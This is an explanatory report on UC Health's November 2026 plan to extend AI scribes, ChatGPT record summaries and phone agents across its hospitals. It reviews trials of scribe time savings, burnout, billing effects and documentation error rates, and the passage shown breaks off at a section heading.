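# UC Health's November 2026 plan to expand AI for clinical notes and patient questions

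## What did UC Health announce?

UC Health is the University of California's system of hospitals and clinics that also train doctors and carry out medical research. It includes UCLA Health, UCSF Health in San Francisco, UC San Diego Health, UC Davis Health and UCI Health in Irvine. It is not connected to two other American hospital systems with similar names, UC Health in Cincinnati and UCHealth in Colorado. On November 17, 2026, UC Health's leaders told the university's Board of Regents how they plan to expand the use of artificial intelligence in their medical centers. They discussed software that writes up patient visits, adding ChatGPT to the medical record, and AI systems that talk with patients on the phone.

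The Board of Regents governs the whole university, according to Hamilton's *UC Regents recap* (2022), and hospitals are only part of its business. At the same two-day meeting, the board presented a state budget request for an extra $335.5 million in ongoing support, according to *Regents present annual state funding request, seeking billions for new projects* (2026) in the Daily Bruin, UCLA's student newspaper. A Health Services Committee handles much of the hospital business. Its members, listed in the UC Board of Regents' *Notice of Meeting* (2026) for September, include several regents, the chancellors of six campuses and David Rubin, the executive vice president in charge of UC Health.

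### The terms

A medical record is the electronic file of a patient's notes, test results, medications and letters. Hospitals keep these records in specialized software, and UC uses software from a company called Epic. The file can be enormous for a patient with a long illness, and a doctor may have only a few minutes to read it before seeing the patient.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can summarize, draft and converse. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, and they sometimes produce a fabrication, a statement that nothing in the conversation or the record supports.

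An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. A model on its own could draft a message proposing a follow-up appointment, while an agent with access to the clinic's calendar could book it. Someone may catch a mistake in the draft before it is sent, but a wrong booking has already been made by the time anyone sees it.

People who run these systems distinguish two kinds of supervision. With a human in the loop, a person checks the AI's output before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads and corrects a drafted note before signing it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts first, and a person monitors it and corrects it afterward. Live phone calls mostly require the second kind, since nobody can approve each sentence before the patient hears it. "Human oversight" could mean either one, so a hospital that promises it hasn't told patients whether a person will check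 the AI's output before it takes effect.

### What the speakers promised

The Regents met at UCSF's Mission Bay Conference Center in San Francisco. The details of the AI discussion come from the Daily Bruin's *UC Health plans to increase AI's role in taking notes* (2026), which mostly paraphrases the speakers. The account below depends a good deal on small differences of wording, such as "once approved" and "if successful", and some of that wording may be the reporter's.

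AI scribes are the part of the plan that already exists. A scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note for the patient's medical record. Suresh Gunasekaran, the president and chief executive of UCSF Health, said that every UC campus with a hospital already uses one. That doesn't show how many doctors at each campus use the scribe, or for what share of their visits.

Some campuses already use AI for other writing. Katherine Andriole, associate dean for health AI strategy and innovation at UCLA's medical school, said UCLA Health uses AI to help write discharge summaries, the records of a hospital stay prepared when a patient leaves. Physicians there also use AI to answer patients' questions online and to help radiologists with X-rays and other imaging, according to a June UCLA Health press release cited by the Daily Bruin.

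Smitha Ganeshan, the medical director for AI programs at UCSF Health, said that ChatGPT will be added to the medical records software at all UC medical centers once administrators approve it, which they have not yet done. She said that before an appointment or a procedure, clinicians have to find the relevant facts in a very long file. AI-written summaries of the patient's record are meant to help, and her team has tried them with 100 clinicians. She also spoke of supporting "clinical and operational workflows", which could cover much more than summaries.

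It isn't clear which administrators Ganeshan meant. They could be at UCSF, at each medical center or in the university's central office, which affects how likely the same tool is to appear everywhere. The newspaper also didn't report what they would need to see before giving approval. The word "once" suggests that Ganeshan expects them to approve, but a single word in a paraphrase is weak evidence.

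Rubin said that if a pilot at UC San Diego Health succeeds, all UC campuses will be offered AI agents that answer calls and help patients prepare for procedures. Karandeep Singh, UC San Diego Health's chief health AI officer, said the agents already in use there help patients prepare for colonoscopies and schedule follow-up appointments, which leaves nurses more time for other duties.

Rubin's promise leaves open what counts as "successful" and whether every campus would accept what is "offered". The Daily Bruin reports no definition of success. Plausible measures include fewer missed colonoscopies, shorter waits on the phone, nursing hours saved and an absence of harmful advice, and an agent could do well on one and badly on another. A campus can also turn down an offer, and this seems to be how UC Health generally works. According to the minutes in the UC Board of Regents' *Health Services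 Committee* (2026), Rubin told the committee in May that the strategic plan tries to balance decentralization with collective action, with campuses managing their own challenges and working together where that makes sense. So even if everyone agrees that the pilot succeeded, some UC hospitals could end up with phone agents and others without them.

Gunasekaran said that AI often doesn't work as its developers advertise, and that he and other leaders plan to make sure every tool gets thorough testing before any UC campus uses it. Ganeshan, by contrast, said that UC risks missing out because its own enterprise platforms aren't always at the cutting edge, and she pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry invests in AI. These positions are compatible, but Gunasekaran's favors a slower schedule and Ganeshan's a faster one, and the reports from the meeting include no decision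 on how long a test should run when a newer model is already on sale. The reported objection from the board's side came from Jordan Roiland, a UCSF medical student and the student regent-designate (next in line for the student seat on the board), who worried that AI-written notes would weaken doctors' memory of their patients.

### What is new in the plan

According to the newspaper's headline, UC Health is increasing AI's role in taking notes and answering patient questions. UC Health has used AI to take notes for some time, though the headline, a fair summary of a long discussion, could easily suggest that this is new. Every campus with a hospital already has an AI scribe, so note-taking can expand only to more clinicians and more kinds of visit, and no speaker is reported as having set a target for that. Using AI to answer written questions isn't new either, at least at UCLA.

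Most of the expansion is in the other two tools, the chart summary and the phone agent. Doctors read the summary before a visit, and it is harder to check than a scribe's note, which matters for safety. A doctor can check the scribe's draft against their memory of the visit, but a doctor who relies on a summary because they had no time to read the file has much less to check it against. The phone agent deals with patients directly, with no clinician on the line.

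The story's opening sentence also slightly overstates what the rest of the story describes. It says UC Health is about to start integrating "AI agents" into medical records software. Later details show that the tool is ChatGPT, that it still needs approval, and that summarizing is the only use reported to have been tested. Software that condenses a file for a doctor to read isn't an agent in the sense defined above. It could become one if UC later let it place orders or send messages, which would require a different kind of supervision, but the story doesn't report any speaker proposing that.

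### Was there a vote, a date or a budget?

The Daily Bruin doesn't give a launch date or budget for the plan, or report a vote on it by the Regents. The university's page for the meeting, the UC Board of Regents' *Videos* (2026), doesn't include these details either. It lists session times and links to recordings but doesn't show which session covered AI.

The regents may still have voted on the plan, since a news story can omit a vote, particularly a routine one. Regents' agendas mark each item as "Action" or "Discussion". In the UC Board of Regents' notice for September, approving old minutes was an action, while an update on public insurance programs was a discussion. Neither the newspaper story nor the page of recordings shows which label the AI item carried. It sounds like a discussion, since officials described their plans and took questions, and the only approval mentioned was to come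 from administrators. The official minutes should show whether there was a vote. They usually follow a couple of months later, because the Health Services Committee normally approves the minutes of one meeting at the next.

For now, the plan is most safely described as a statement of intent by the people who run the hospitals. It may not need a vote by the Regents. There is no support for saying that the Regents approved ChatGPT for medical records, or for giving a particular year for the rollout.

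Two days after the hospital leaders spoke, UC announced a systemwide agreement with OpenAI that will cost $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), which cited the Los Angeles Times. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the purchase of ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, for students and faculty. The $1.2 million shouldn't be read as the cost of putting ChatGPT into patients' records.

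### The pressures on the hospitals

Six months earlier, UC Health's leaders had given the Regents a fairly bleak account of the system's position. The UC Office of the President's *Review of the UC Health Division 2025–2028 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went to the Health Services Committee on May 5, lists rising costs, workforce shortages and a growing reliance on government payers. These are public insurance programs, chiefly Medicare, which covers older people, and Medi-Cal, which covers Californians on low incomes. They generally pay hospitals less than private insurers do, so a hospital earns less for the same work when more of its patients are covered by them. The Office of the President adds that the federal government is cutting its support for such programs while they cover more and more of UC's patients.

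Patient numbers are also rising, with the UC Office of the President describing "unprecedented patient volumes", especially in emergency departments. Rubin told the committee that as community programs close and more people go without insurance, more of them come to UC's emergency rooms. He expects all this to get worse, as Huss (2026) reported in *UC Health proposes $36.7 million budget to expand research, healthcare access*.

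UCLA's average inpatient occupancy is above 100 percent, according to the UC Office of the President's *Update on Integration of the UCLA West Valley Medical Center* (2026), so on an average day it has more inpatients than beds meant for them. In March 2024, UCLA Health bought a hospital with 260 licensed beds in the San Fernando Valley. It has since moved nearly 800 patients there from its hospitals in Westwood and Santa Monica.

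The link between the November plan and the difficulty of hiring nurses and doctors is mostly an inference. Software that gives staff back part of their day is attractive to a hospital that can't hire enough of them, and Singh made that case for the phone agents when he said that they free nurses for other duties. But the May review doesn't mention scribes, ChatGPT or phone agents. Huss summarized its fifth objective as increasing the use of AI and data analysis, while the original wording is about using systemwide data and infrastructure to support patient care, research and innovation. The progress listed under that objective is mainly groundwork, such as a modernized data platform and a central collection of clinical notes from all six of UC's academic health locations, and AI appears there as something the platform should make possible.

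The tools also address some of these pressures better than others. Time saved on notes and phone calls could ease the staff shortage, but it does little about what Medi-Cal pays. It also doesn't add beds, though quicker discharge paperwork might conceivably free one a little sooner.

The same review contains a proposed budget of $36.7 million for 2026–27. Headlines about this "UC Health" budget can mislead, because it covers only the central division in the university's Office of the President, which coordinates policy, data and advocacy across the system. The hospitals' own finances are much larger: UCLA's community clinics within ten miles of the San Fernando Valley hospital alone collect more than $200 million in professional fees, by the UC Office of the President's count. The proposed division budget is about 3.5 percent larger than the year before, with increases for staff costs, research,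 partnerships and data analytics. The review's account of it lists nothing for scribes, ChatGPT or phone agents. About 68 percent of the division's funding comes from the academic health centers. If the centers buy these tools, most of the cost will probably fall on their own budgets, which are already under strain.

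## Do AI scribes save doctors time?

In the better studies, AI scribes save doctors between 8 and 20 minutes on notes over a full day of clinic, but have much less effect on the work doctors do in the evening. Doctors who get a scribe also tend to report less burnout, even when the scribe saves them hardly any time.

### From the conversation to the record

At UCSF, a physician using an AI scribe first asks the patient and anyone else in the room for permission, then starts a smartphone app, according to *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026). Paul Lukac, UCLA Health's chief AI officer, told Thomas (2025) in *Q&A* that the doctor similarly leaves a phone on in the room and runs the visit as usual.

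The software turns the sound into text and works out who said what, a step engineers call speaker diarization. If a patient's husband mentions that he has stopped taking his own blood pressure pills, the software must not record that the patient stopped taking them. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of scribes in England, explains that a language model then turns the transcript into a note.

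To turn the transcript into a note, the model has to drop the small talk, gather remarks about one symptom from different points in the conversation, and put everything under the headings doctors expect. Stanford uses DAX Copilot, a Microsoft scribe that works inside Epic. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the draft arrives there within minutes of the end of the recording, in four parts: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Because such scribes work from sound, doctors who want an examination finding in the note have to say it aloud or add it afterward.

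The clinician then reads, corrects and signs the draft, and it goes into the medical record. Stanford's version adds a statement that the doctor told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text. The time saving is uncertain because, although producing the draft takes the doctor almost no effort, checking it takes time, and doctors do find mistakes that matter. A doctor who used to type a short note from a template may not save any time.

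### Which scribes UC uses, and how often

UCSF began trying AI scribes in August 2023. It chose Ambience AutoScribe for its outpatient clinics and offered it across the organization from December 2024. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) report in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* that UCSF used two commercial tools up to April 2025. UCLA tested DAX Copilot and Nabla, and UCLA Health says about 1,000 people there use scribes.

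The other campuses' products are harder to identify. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (JAMA, April 2026), covered five centers, including UC Davis and UCSF. The centers used Ambience, DAX Copilot or Abridge, alone or in combination, but the study doesn't match products to hospitals. UC San Diego Health tells patients about its notetaking tool without naming the product.

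In *Contemporary Challenges with AI in Healthcare*, an August 2026 presentation for the Medical Board of California, Singh reported 10,000 monthly uses of UC San Diego's scribe per 500 active users. That is 20 uses per person per month, or about one each working day. Clinicians in the five-center study averaged about 20 visits a week, so if clinicians at UC San Diego see a similar number, a typical user turns the scribe on for roughly a quarter of visits. This estimate is rough, since some users may see far fewer patients.

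Singh also reported 90,000 monthly uses of two tools that rework existing notes. One has more than 800 active monthly users and the other more than 3,000. The number of notes could be much smaller, because a clinician can run the same note through a tool several times. These tools don't need a recording, and the scribe trials didn't test them.

### Minutes spent on notes

People who say AI scribes "save time" often combine three outcomes: time spent on notes, after-hours work, and burnout. Researchers measure the first two with logs from the medical records software, and burnout with questionnaires. After-hours work, which doctors call "pajama time," includes messages and test results as well as notes. A scribe can improve one of these outcomes without changing the others.

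UCLA ran the first randomized trial of AI scribes, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the results of the trial, which Lukac led. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of working, and followed them for two months from November 2024. The main outcome was the change in the time each physician spent writing a note.

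Physicians with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5 percent compared with physicians who had no scribe. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 1.8 to 17.2 percent, so Nabla probably saves some time, though perhaps very little. For DAX Copilot the estimate was a cut of 1.7 percent, and the interval ran from a 9.4 percent cut to a 5.9 percent increase. The two intervals overlap a lot, and the physicians reported that the scribes performed similarly, so these results don't establish that Nabla is the better product.

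Before the trial, physicians in the Nabla group spent an average of 4 minutes 30 seconds on each note. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day and wrote a note for each would spend 90 minutes on notes. A 9.5 percent saving would be about eight and a half minutes a day, with a confidence interval from a minute and a half to fifteen and a half minutes.

UCLA's before-and-after figures show a similar result. Average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the group with no scribe. The difference is 23 seconds, or just under 8 minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have credited Nabla with all 41 seconds, or almost 14 minutes a day.

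The physicians used their scribes in about three out of ten visits. If the averages cover all their notes, as seems likely, the saving on notes the scribe drafted could be much larger than 9.5 percent. But physicians may have used the scribe where they expected it to help most, in which case using it for the other visits would save less time per note. The software may also have improved in the two years since the trial, and better drafts should need less editing.

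The University of Wisconsin's trial was smaller and found a bigger effect. In Afshar and Baumann (2026), *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians, were randomly assigned to start using Abridge in one of three waves. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* classes this as a stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually gets the tool and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Time spent on notes fell by 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes) per eight-hour workday, with an interval from 15 to 26 minutes. The researchers excluded the most extreme 0.5 percent of observations, which they attributed to how they had adjusted the data to a standard workday.

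The Wisconsin clinicians were probably more eager to use an AI scribe than UCLA's. They had to see at least 20 patients a week and be willing to use the scribe, and the median clinician used it for 71 percent of notes. Differences between the products or in how the researchers measured time could also explain some of the gap.

A third trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, May 2026), gave 160 volunteers at an academic medical center one of two scribes and later switched them to the other. One product saved 3.2 more minutes a day on notes than the other, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.9 minutes. The trial apparently didn't compare either scribe with usual care, so it can help a hospital choose between products but can't show how much time either one saves.

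### Why volunteers and before-and-after figures mislead

The five-center study is the largest controlled comparison that includes UC hospitals. Rotenstein and her colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom received a scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The scribes weren't assigned at random, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in note time among clinicians without scribes from each adopter's change over the same months. By this measure, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled patient time (interval 13.7 to 18.3), about 10 percent less time.

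Savings varied widely around this average. The saving was about 27 minutes in primary care and 7 in surgery. It was also about 27 minutes for clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits, but only about a third of adopters used it that much. UC might save more time by getting existing users to use the scribe more often than by giving it to new ones. But heavy users may save more because the scribe suits their work, in which case others might not save as much by using it more.

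Studies without a comparison group tend to report larger savings. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, UCSF researchers tracked 310 physicians who chose to adopt Ambience. Their time on notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, a saving of 39 minutes over eight hours. That is more than twice the figure from the five-center study, to which UCSF contributed more adopters than any other center. The UCSF physicians used the scribe in almost 60 percent of visits, which may explain part of the difference. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, as it did among the UCLA doctors with no scribe. Doctors may also sign up when their paperwork is unusually bad, and it would then tend to ease even without a scribe.

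A study without a comparison group can also underestimate a scribe's benefit. In the five-center study, clinicians without a scribe went from spending 2.55 hours on notes per eight scheduled hours to spending 2.66, so comparing scribe users only with their own earlier times would have made the scribe look less useful than it was.

Another problem is that doctors who volunteer to use a scribe may differ from those who don't. I.M. Matters (2025) reported on 14 primary care practices that offered 181 clinicians a program combining an AI scribe with human review. Only 66 enrolled. They had an average of 691 patients each, compared with 544 for the others, and were more likely to be women. Clinicians with more patients have more notes to write and probably more to gain. At UCSF, physicians who were already slow at notes accounted for most of the time saved. Difference-in-differences analysis removes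 any lasting gap between adopters and other doctors, but it can't fully correct for doctors who sign up just as their workload is changing. If UC extends scribes to doctors who didn't ask for one, it shouldn't count on the same saving per doctor.

Kaiser Permanente, a health system many times the size of any UC campus, has reported the largest total time savings. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites nearly 16,000 hours saved by more than 7,000 Kaiser physicians, which works out to about 2 hours and 20 minutes each. The paper classes Kaiser's reports as before-and-after comparisons.

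Whether 16,000 hours is a large saving depends on the period it covers. Ekstrom gives ten weeks, but that seems to be the period covered by an earlier, smaller Kaiser report. *Beyond human ears* describes a large health system, very likely Kaiser, where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. If scribes saved the 16,000 hours across those visits, they saved 23 seconds per visit, or a little over 2 minutes a week for each physician.

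Some of that saving may not be due to the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* summarizes a study of 3,442 physicians, probably Kaiser's first report. Note time per visit fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for physicians who used a scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for those who didn't. The scribe would therefore account for about 12 seconds of the saving per visit.

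Pooling all the studies doesn't settle whether scribes save time. Ekstrom cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies, generally of low quality, in which scribes cut "documentation workload" by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* estimates a reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a large saving to a moderate loss. The randomized trials and the five-center study are a better guide than either average.

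### Work after hours

There is only weak evidence that a doctor who saves 15 minutes on notes logs off 15 minutes earlier. In the five-center study, after-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, with an interval from 6.8 minutes fewer to 0.5 more. The drop was statistically significant in some of the researchers' alternative analyses, and women who adopted a scribe saved about 6 minutes.

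The Wisconsin result depends on a few extreme values. With all the data, the fall in after-hours work was statistically significant. After the researchers removed the top 3 percent of observations, the estimated fall was 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, and the confidence interval reached zero. In interviews after the trial, ten of the clinicians described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe, a much more favorable picture than the logs showed. Chowdhury and colleagues found that neither of the scribes they tested had much effect on after-hours work.

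When a hospital measures the effect also matters. In the primary care program that I.M. Matters described, after-hours work was 32 percent higher than before on day 10 and 42 percent lower by day 50. A hospital that judged its pilot after two weeks would have concluded that the scribe increased after-hours work. The program also used human reviewers, unlike an ordinary AI scribe, and they may have contributed to the later improvement.

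One likely reason for the small effect is that notes are only part of what doctors do at night. UCSF's measure of after-hours work also includes orders, messages and reading patients' files, which a scribe doesn't help with.

### Burnout

UCLA's trial measured burnout and strain with three questionnaires. The table gives the differences from physicians who had no scribe, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

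| Questionnaire | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Z, burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

DAX Copilot did at least as well as Nabla on all three, even though it barely changed the time physicians spent on notes. Something other than saved time seems to be making them feel better. The UCSF researchers suggest that doctors with a scribe no longer have to remember the whole visit until they can write it up. Rotenstein and her colleagues, who didn't measure burnout, suggest that doctors may value being able to spend less time on notes and more on other work.

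The improvement in reported burnout may also partly reflect the physicians' knowledge of whether they had been given a scribe, since people who receive a tool they wanted may rate their working lives more highly for a while. Trials can't easily avoid this problem because doctors will almost certainly notice whether they have a scribe. Burnout was also a secondary outcome in the UCLA trial, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the result.

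The main outcome at Wisconsin was well-being. The researchers concluded that the scribe reduced exhaustion and disengagement from other people but didn't significantly increase professional fulfillment, according to Consultant360.

The most dramatic burnout figure comes from a weaker study, which compared surveys before and after scribe use and had no control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) found that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. The paper's listed affiliations include Abridge, which sells scribes. A pilot in another medical group, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found no significant change in burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden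 in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled studies like these, and its range of expected results for a new hospital included no improvement.

Surveys are also a poor way to measure time. At UCSF, 86.5 percent of the physicians surveyed said that the scribe had cut their time on notes, but the amount they thought they had saved had no clear relation to the change recorded in the log. The researchers estimated that a physician whose note time hadn't changed had a 31 percent chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it. When a hospital announces that most of its doctors feel they save time, this is decent evidence that they like the scribe, but not that they spend less time on notes.

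### Where the time goes

Clinicians in the five-center study spent about seven hours in the medical record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Notes took up less than three of those seven hours, so a 10 percent cut in note time reduced total time in the record by only 3 percent, or 13.4 minutes. Total time also fell by slightly fewer minutes than note time did. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Rotenstein and her colleagues think some of the time saved on notes may have gone into checking notes, answering messages and reviewing test results. They didn't measure this directly.

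AI scribes may create more reading for whoever opens the file next. *For the record*, a review of the research, notes that several studies that found less time spent on notes also found longer notes. If scribes make notes longer, UC's planned ChatGPT summaries will partly be condensing padding added by another AI tool.

Doctors with scribes also see slightly more patients. Adopters in the five-center study had 0.49 more visits a week (interval 0.17 to 0.81). At UCSF alone, Holmgren and colleagues found 0.80 more visits a week (interval 0.05 to 1.56). At those rates, a hundred doctors with scribes would see about 50 to 80 more patients a week in total, which is worth having in a system as crowded as UC's but won't do much to shorten waits.

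None of these hospitals required doctors to see more patients in return for a scribe, and a different policy could produce different results. One of Roiland's worries at the November meeting was the quality of care "when we're pumping through patient visits", according to the Daily Bruin. The published figures don't show anything like that so far.

The UCSF researchers warn that if doctors feel better without gaining much time, asking them to see more patients could undo the benefit.

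### Fuller records or higher bills?

Scribes also seem to raise hospitals' revenue. Medicare and many other insurers price a doctor's work in relative value units, or RVUs, and more complex visits earn more RVUs. Holmgren and colleagues studied 1.2 million UCSF visits with 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they otherwise would have (interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates. The five-center study, which counted only payments for office visits and similar consultations, found an increase of $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year.

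UCSF reports the same results as a 5.8 percent rise in RVUs and a 2.8 percent rise in visits. So roughly half of the extra billing came from seeing more patients, and the other half from billing more for each visit. People argue about the increase in billing per visit. Holmgren said it remains an open question how much of the gains comes from additional services and how much from changes in coding, the process of translating a visit into billing codes.

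The case in favor is that doctors have been underbilling. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how complicated a decision was. A scribe that records these details lets the hospital charge for work the doctor actually did. The Wisconsin trial offers some support. Professional coders gave each of 6,110 sampled notes a score out of 10 for how well it matched the diagnoses billed. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87, while the rest averaged 5.94.

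The worry is upcoding, or billing for a more complex visit than the patient's care justifies. A scribe could encourage this without anyone intending fraud, by putting every passing mention of a condition into the note. The Wisconsin scores can't rule out upcoding, because a note can match its bill even when the patient's care hasn't changed. Dai and colleagues also see a change in how companies sell scribes. In 2025 Ambience, whose product UCSF uses, advertised that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". This suggests that higher billing is part of what the company is selling, though it doesn't show that UCSF's doctors are upcoding.

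Under ordinary insurance that pays by the visit, employers and workers cover the higher bills through premiums, and taxpayers cover much of the cost in government programs. Even fully accurate coding could therefore raise spending without making any patient healthier. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that fuller records might lead to earlier treatment, but the UCSF and five-center studies didn't measure patients' health.

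Insurers are already responding. In October 2025, Cigna began paying many claims for complex visits at one level lower unless the records clearly support the higher one. UCSF found no increase in denied claims among scribe users, but its data end in April 2025, before Cigna's change, and a count of denials could miss claims that are paid at a lower rate. If insurers also cut their basic rates, as Dai and colleagues expect some to do, hospitals that adopt scribes late could get the lower rates without having had the extra income.

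Replacing human scribes may be a safer source of savings for UC. Afshar and Baumann report that UW Health cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and lowered its costs by $4.4 million. About 15 percent of UCSF's outpatient physicians had a human scribe before it introduced AI scribes, so UCSF may have been able to save money the same way, though it is unclear how much.

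Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note. The audits would help show whether the extra detail in a bill reflects something that came up during the visit. UC San Diego keeps scribe data for at most 30 days, so auditors there would have to listen to the recording within a month of the visit.

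## How accurate are AI-written notes and discharge summaries?

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that UC Davis physicians checked 356 AI-drafted notes and found that 5.3 percent contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, a doctor who used an AI scribe for 20 visits a day would get about one such draft a day.

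### Kinds of error

Suppose a 70-year-old woman sees her doctor about dizziness and brings her husband. She says that she hasn't fainted but has lost weight without trying. She takes hydralazine for her blood pressure, and her husband mentions that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The doctor doesn't examine her abdomen. An AI scribe could make several kinds of errors in its note on this visit.

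| Error | What the draft contains | What would help the doctor catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the weight loss | Remembering that she mentioned it |
| Fabrication | A normal abdominal examination | Remembering that there wasn't one |
| Wrong speaker | Warfarin among her medications | Her existing medication list |
| Wrong negation | A statement that she has fainted | Remembering her answer, and reading closely |
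| Wrong drug | Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, in place of hydralazine | Her existing medication list, and reading closely |

Mistakes like these happen with real products. One UC Davis draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found the skin cream Cetraben recorded as cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. Healthwatch England, a patient organization, found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

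The warfarin error is probably the easiest of these to catch, because it contradicts something already in the file. The invented examination is harder to catch, because the doctor writes "normal abdomen" in many other notes. Dose errors can also look ordinary. In the audit, a doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose.

Many researchers think omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are harder to spot because the rest of the note still reads coherently. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a doctor can delete a false statement but has to reconstruct a missing one from memory, which is part of the work the AI scribe was supposed to remove.

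*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. This is some evidence against the plausible view that omissions are harder to catch. But doctors may read more carefully in an experiment than at the end of a clinic, so it doesn't settle what happens in practice.

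### How often drafts are wrong

The UC Davis pilot is the most relevant study for UC because it used real visits at a UC hospital system. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed a small share of the drafts. They found omissions in 18 percent of the assessed drafts and fabrications in 11.5 percent. In 9.3 percent, the draft included something from the conversation that the scribe misreported or should have left out. About two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no problems.

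The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the doctor's plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

The physicians judged drafts of their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. A doctor who had forgotten a remark couldn't notice that the draft left it out, so the true omission rate may be higher.

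Fox and colleagues' audit compared notes with transcripts instead. They ran 142 consultations, most of them acted or scripted, through three scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two other AI reviewers tried to refute each important one. By this method, 31.3 percent of notes had at least one error (confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6 percent). They estimate there were about 265 separate errors, or roughly one for every two notes. Most could plausibly change a patient's treatment, but the method had already filtered out many minor errors.

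A physician on the research team then checked a sample of 21 of these findings and agreed with 20, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample.

The scribes in the audit had no access to a patient record, so they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date. One scribe recorded a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. A scribe connected to Epic should already have the patient's name. If the invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent.

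Some simulation studies have found much worse results. Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University led a 2025 study of five scribes that found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. The UC Davis physicians reported about one error of at least moderate severity for every six notes. Their survey allowed one severity rating for each type of error in a note, so it could have missed some errors, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

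The Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a clinician or an AI scribe had written them. The clinicians scored higher in every case. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes averaged 20.3. The scores measure organization and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they can't be converted into an error rate.

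The clinicians in that study had no other patients waiting. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* used notes from real outpatient appointments and found the opposite, with average scores of 37.06 out of 40 for AI and 34.6 for clinicians. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate. This is weak evidence because the study compared only 18 pairs of notes. Still, AI notes could easily be worse than those a clinician writes without interruptions but about as good as those a clinician writes when running late.

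UCLA's randomized trial doesn't give a comparable error rate because it surveyed physicians about errors instead of auditing the notes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, notes that both scribes tested in the trial produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

### Why error rates differ so much

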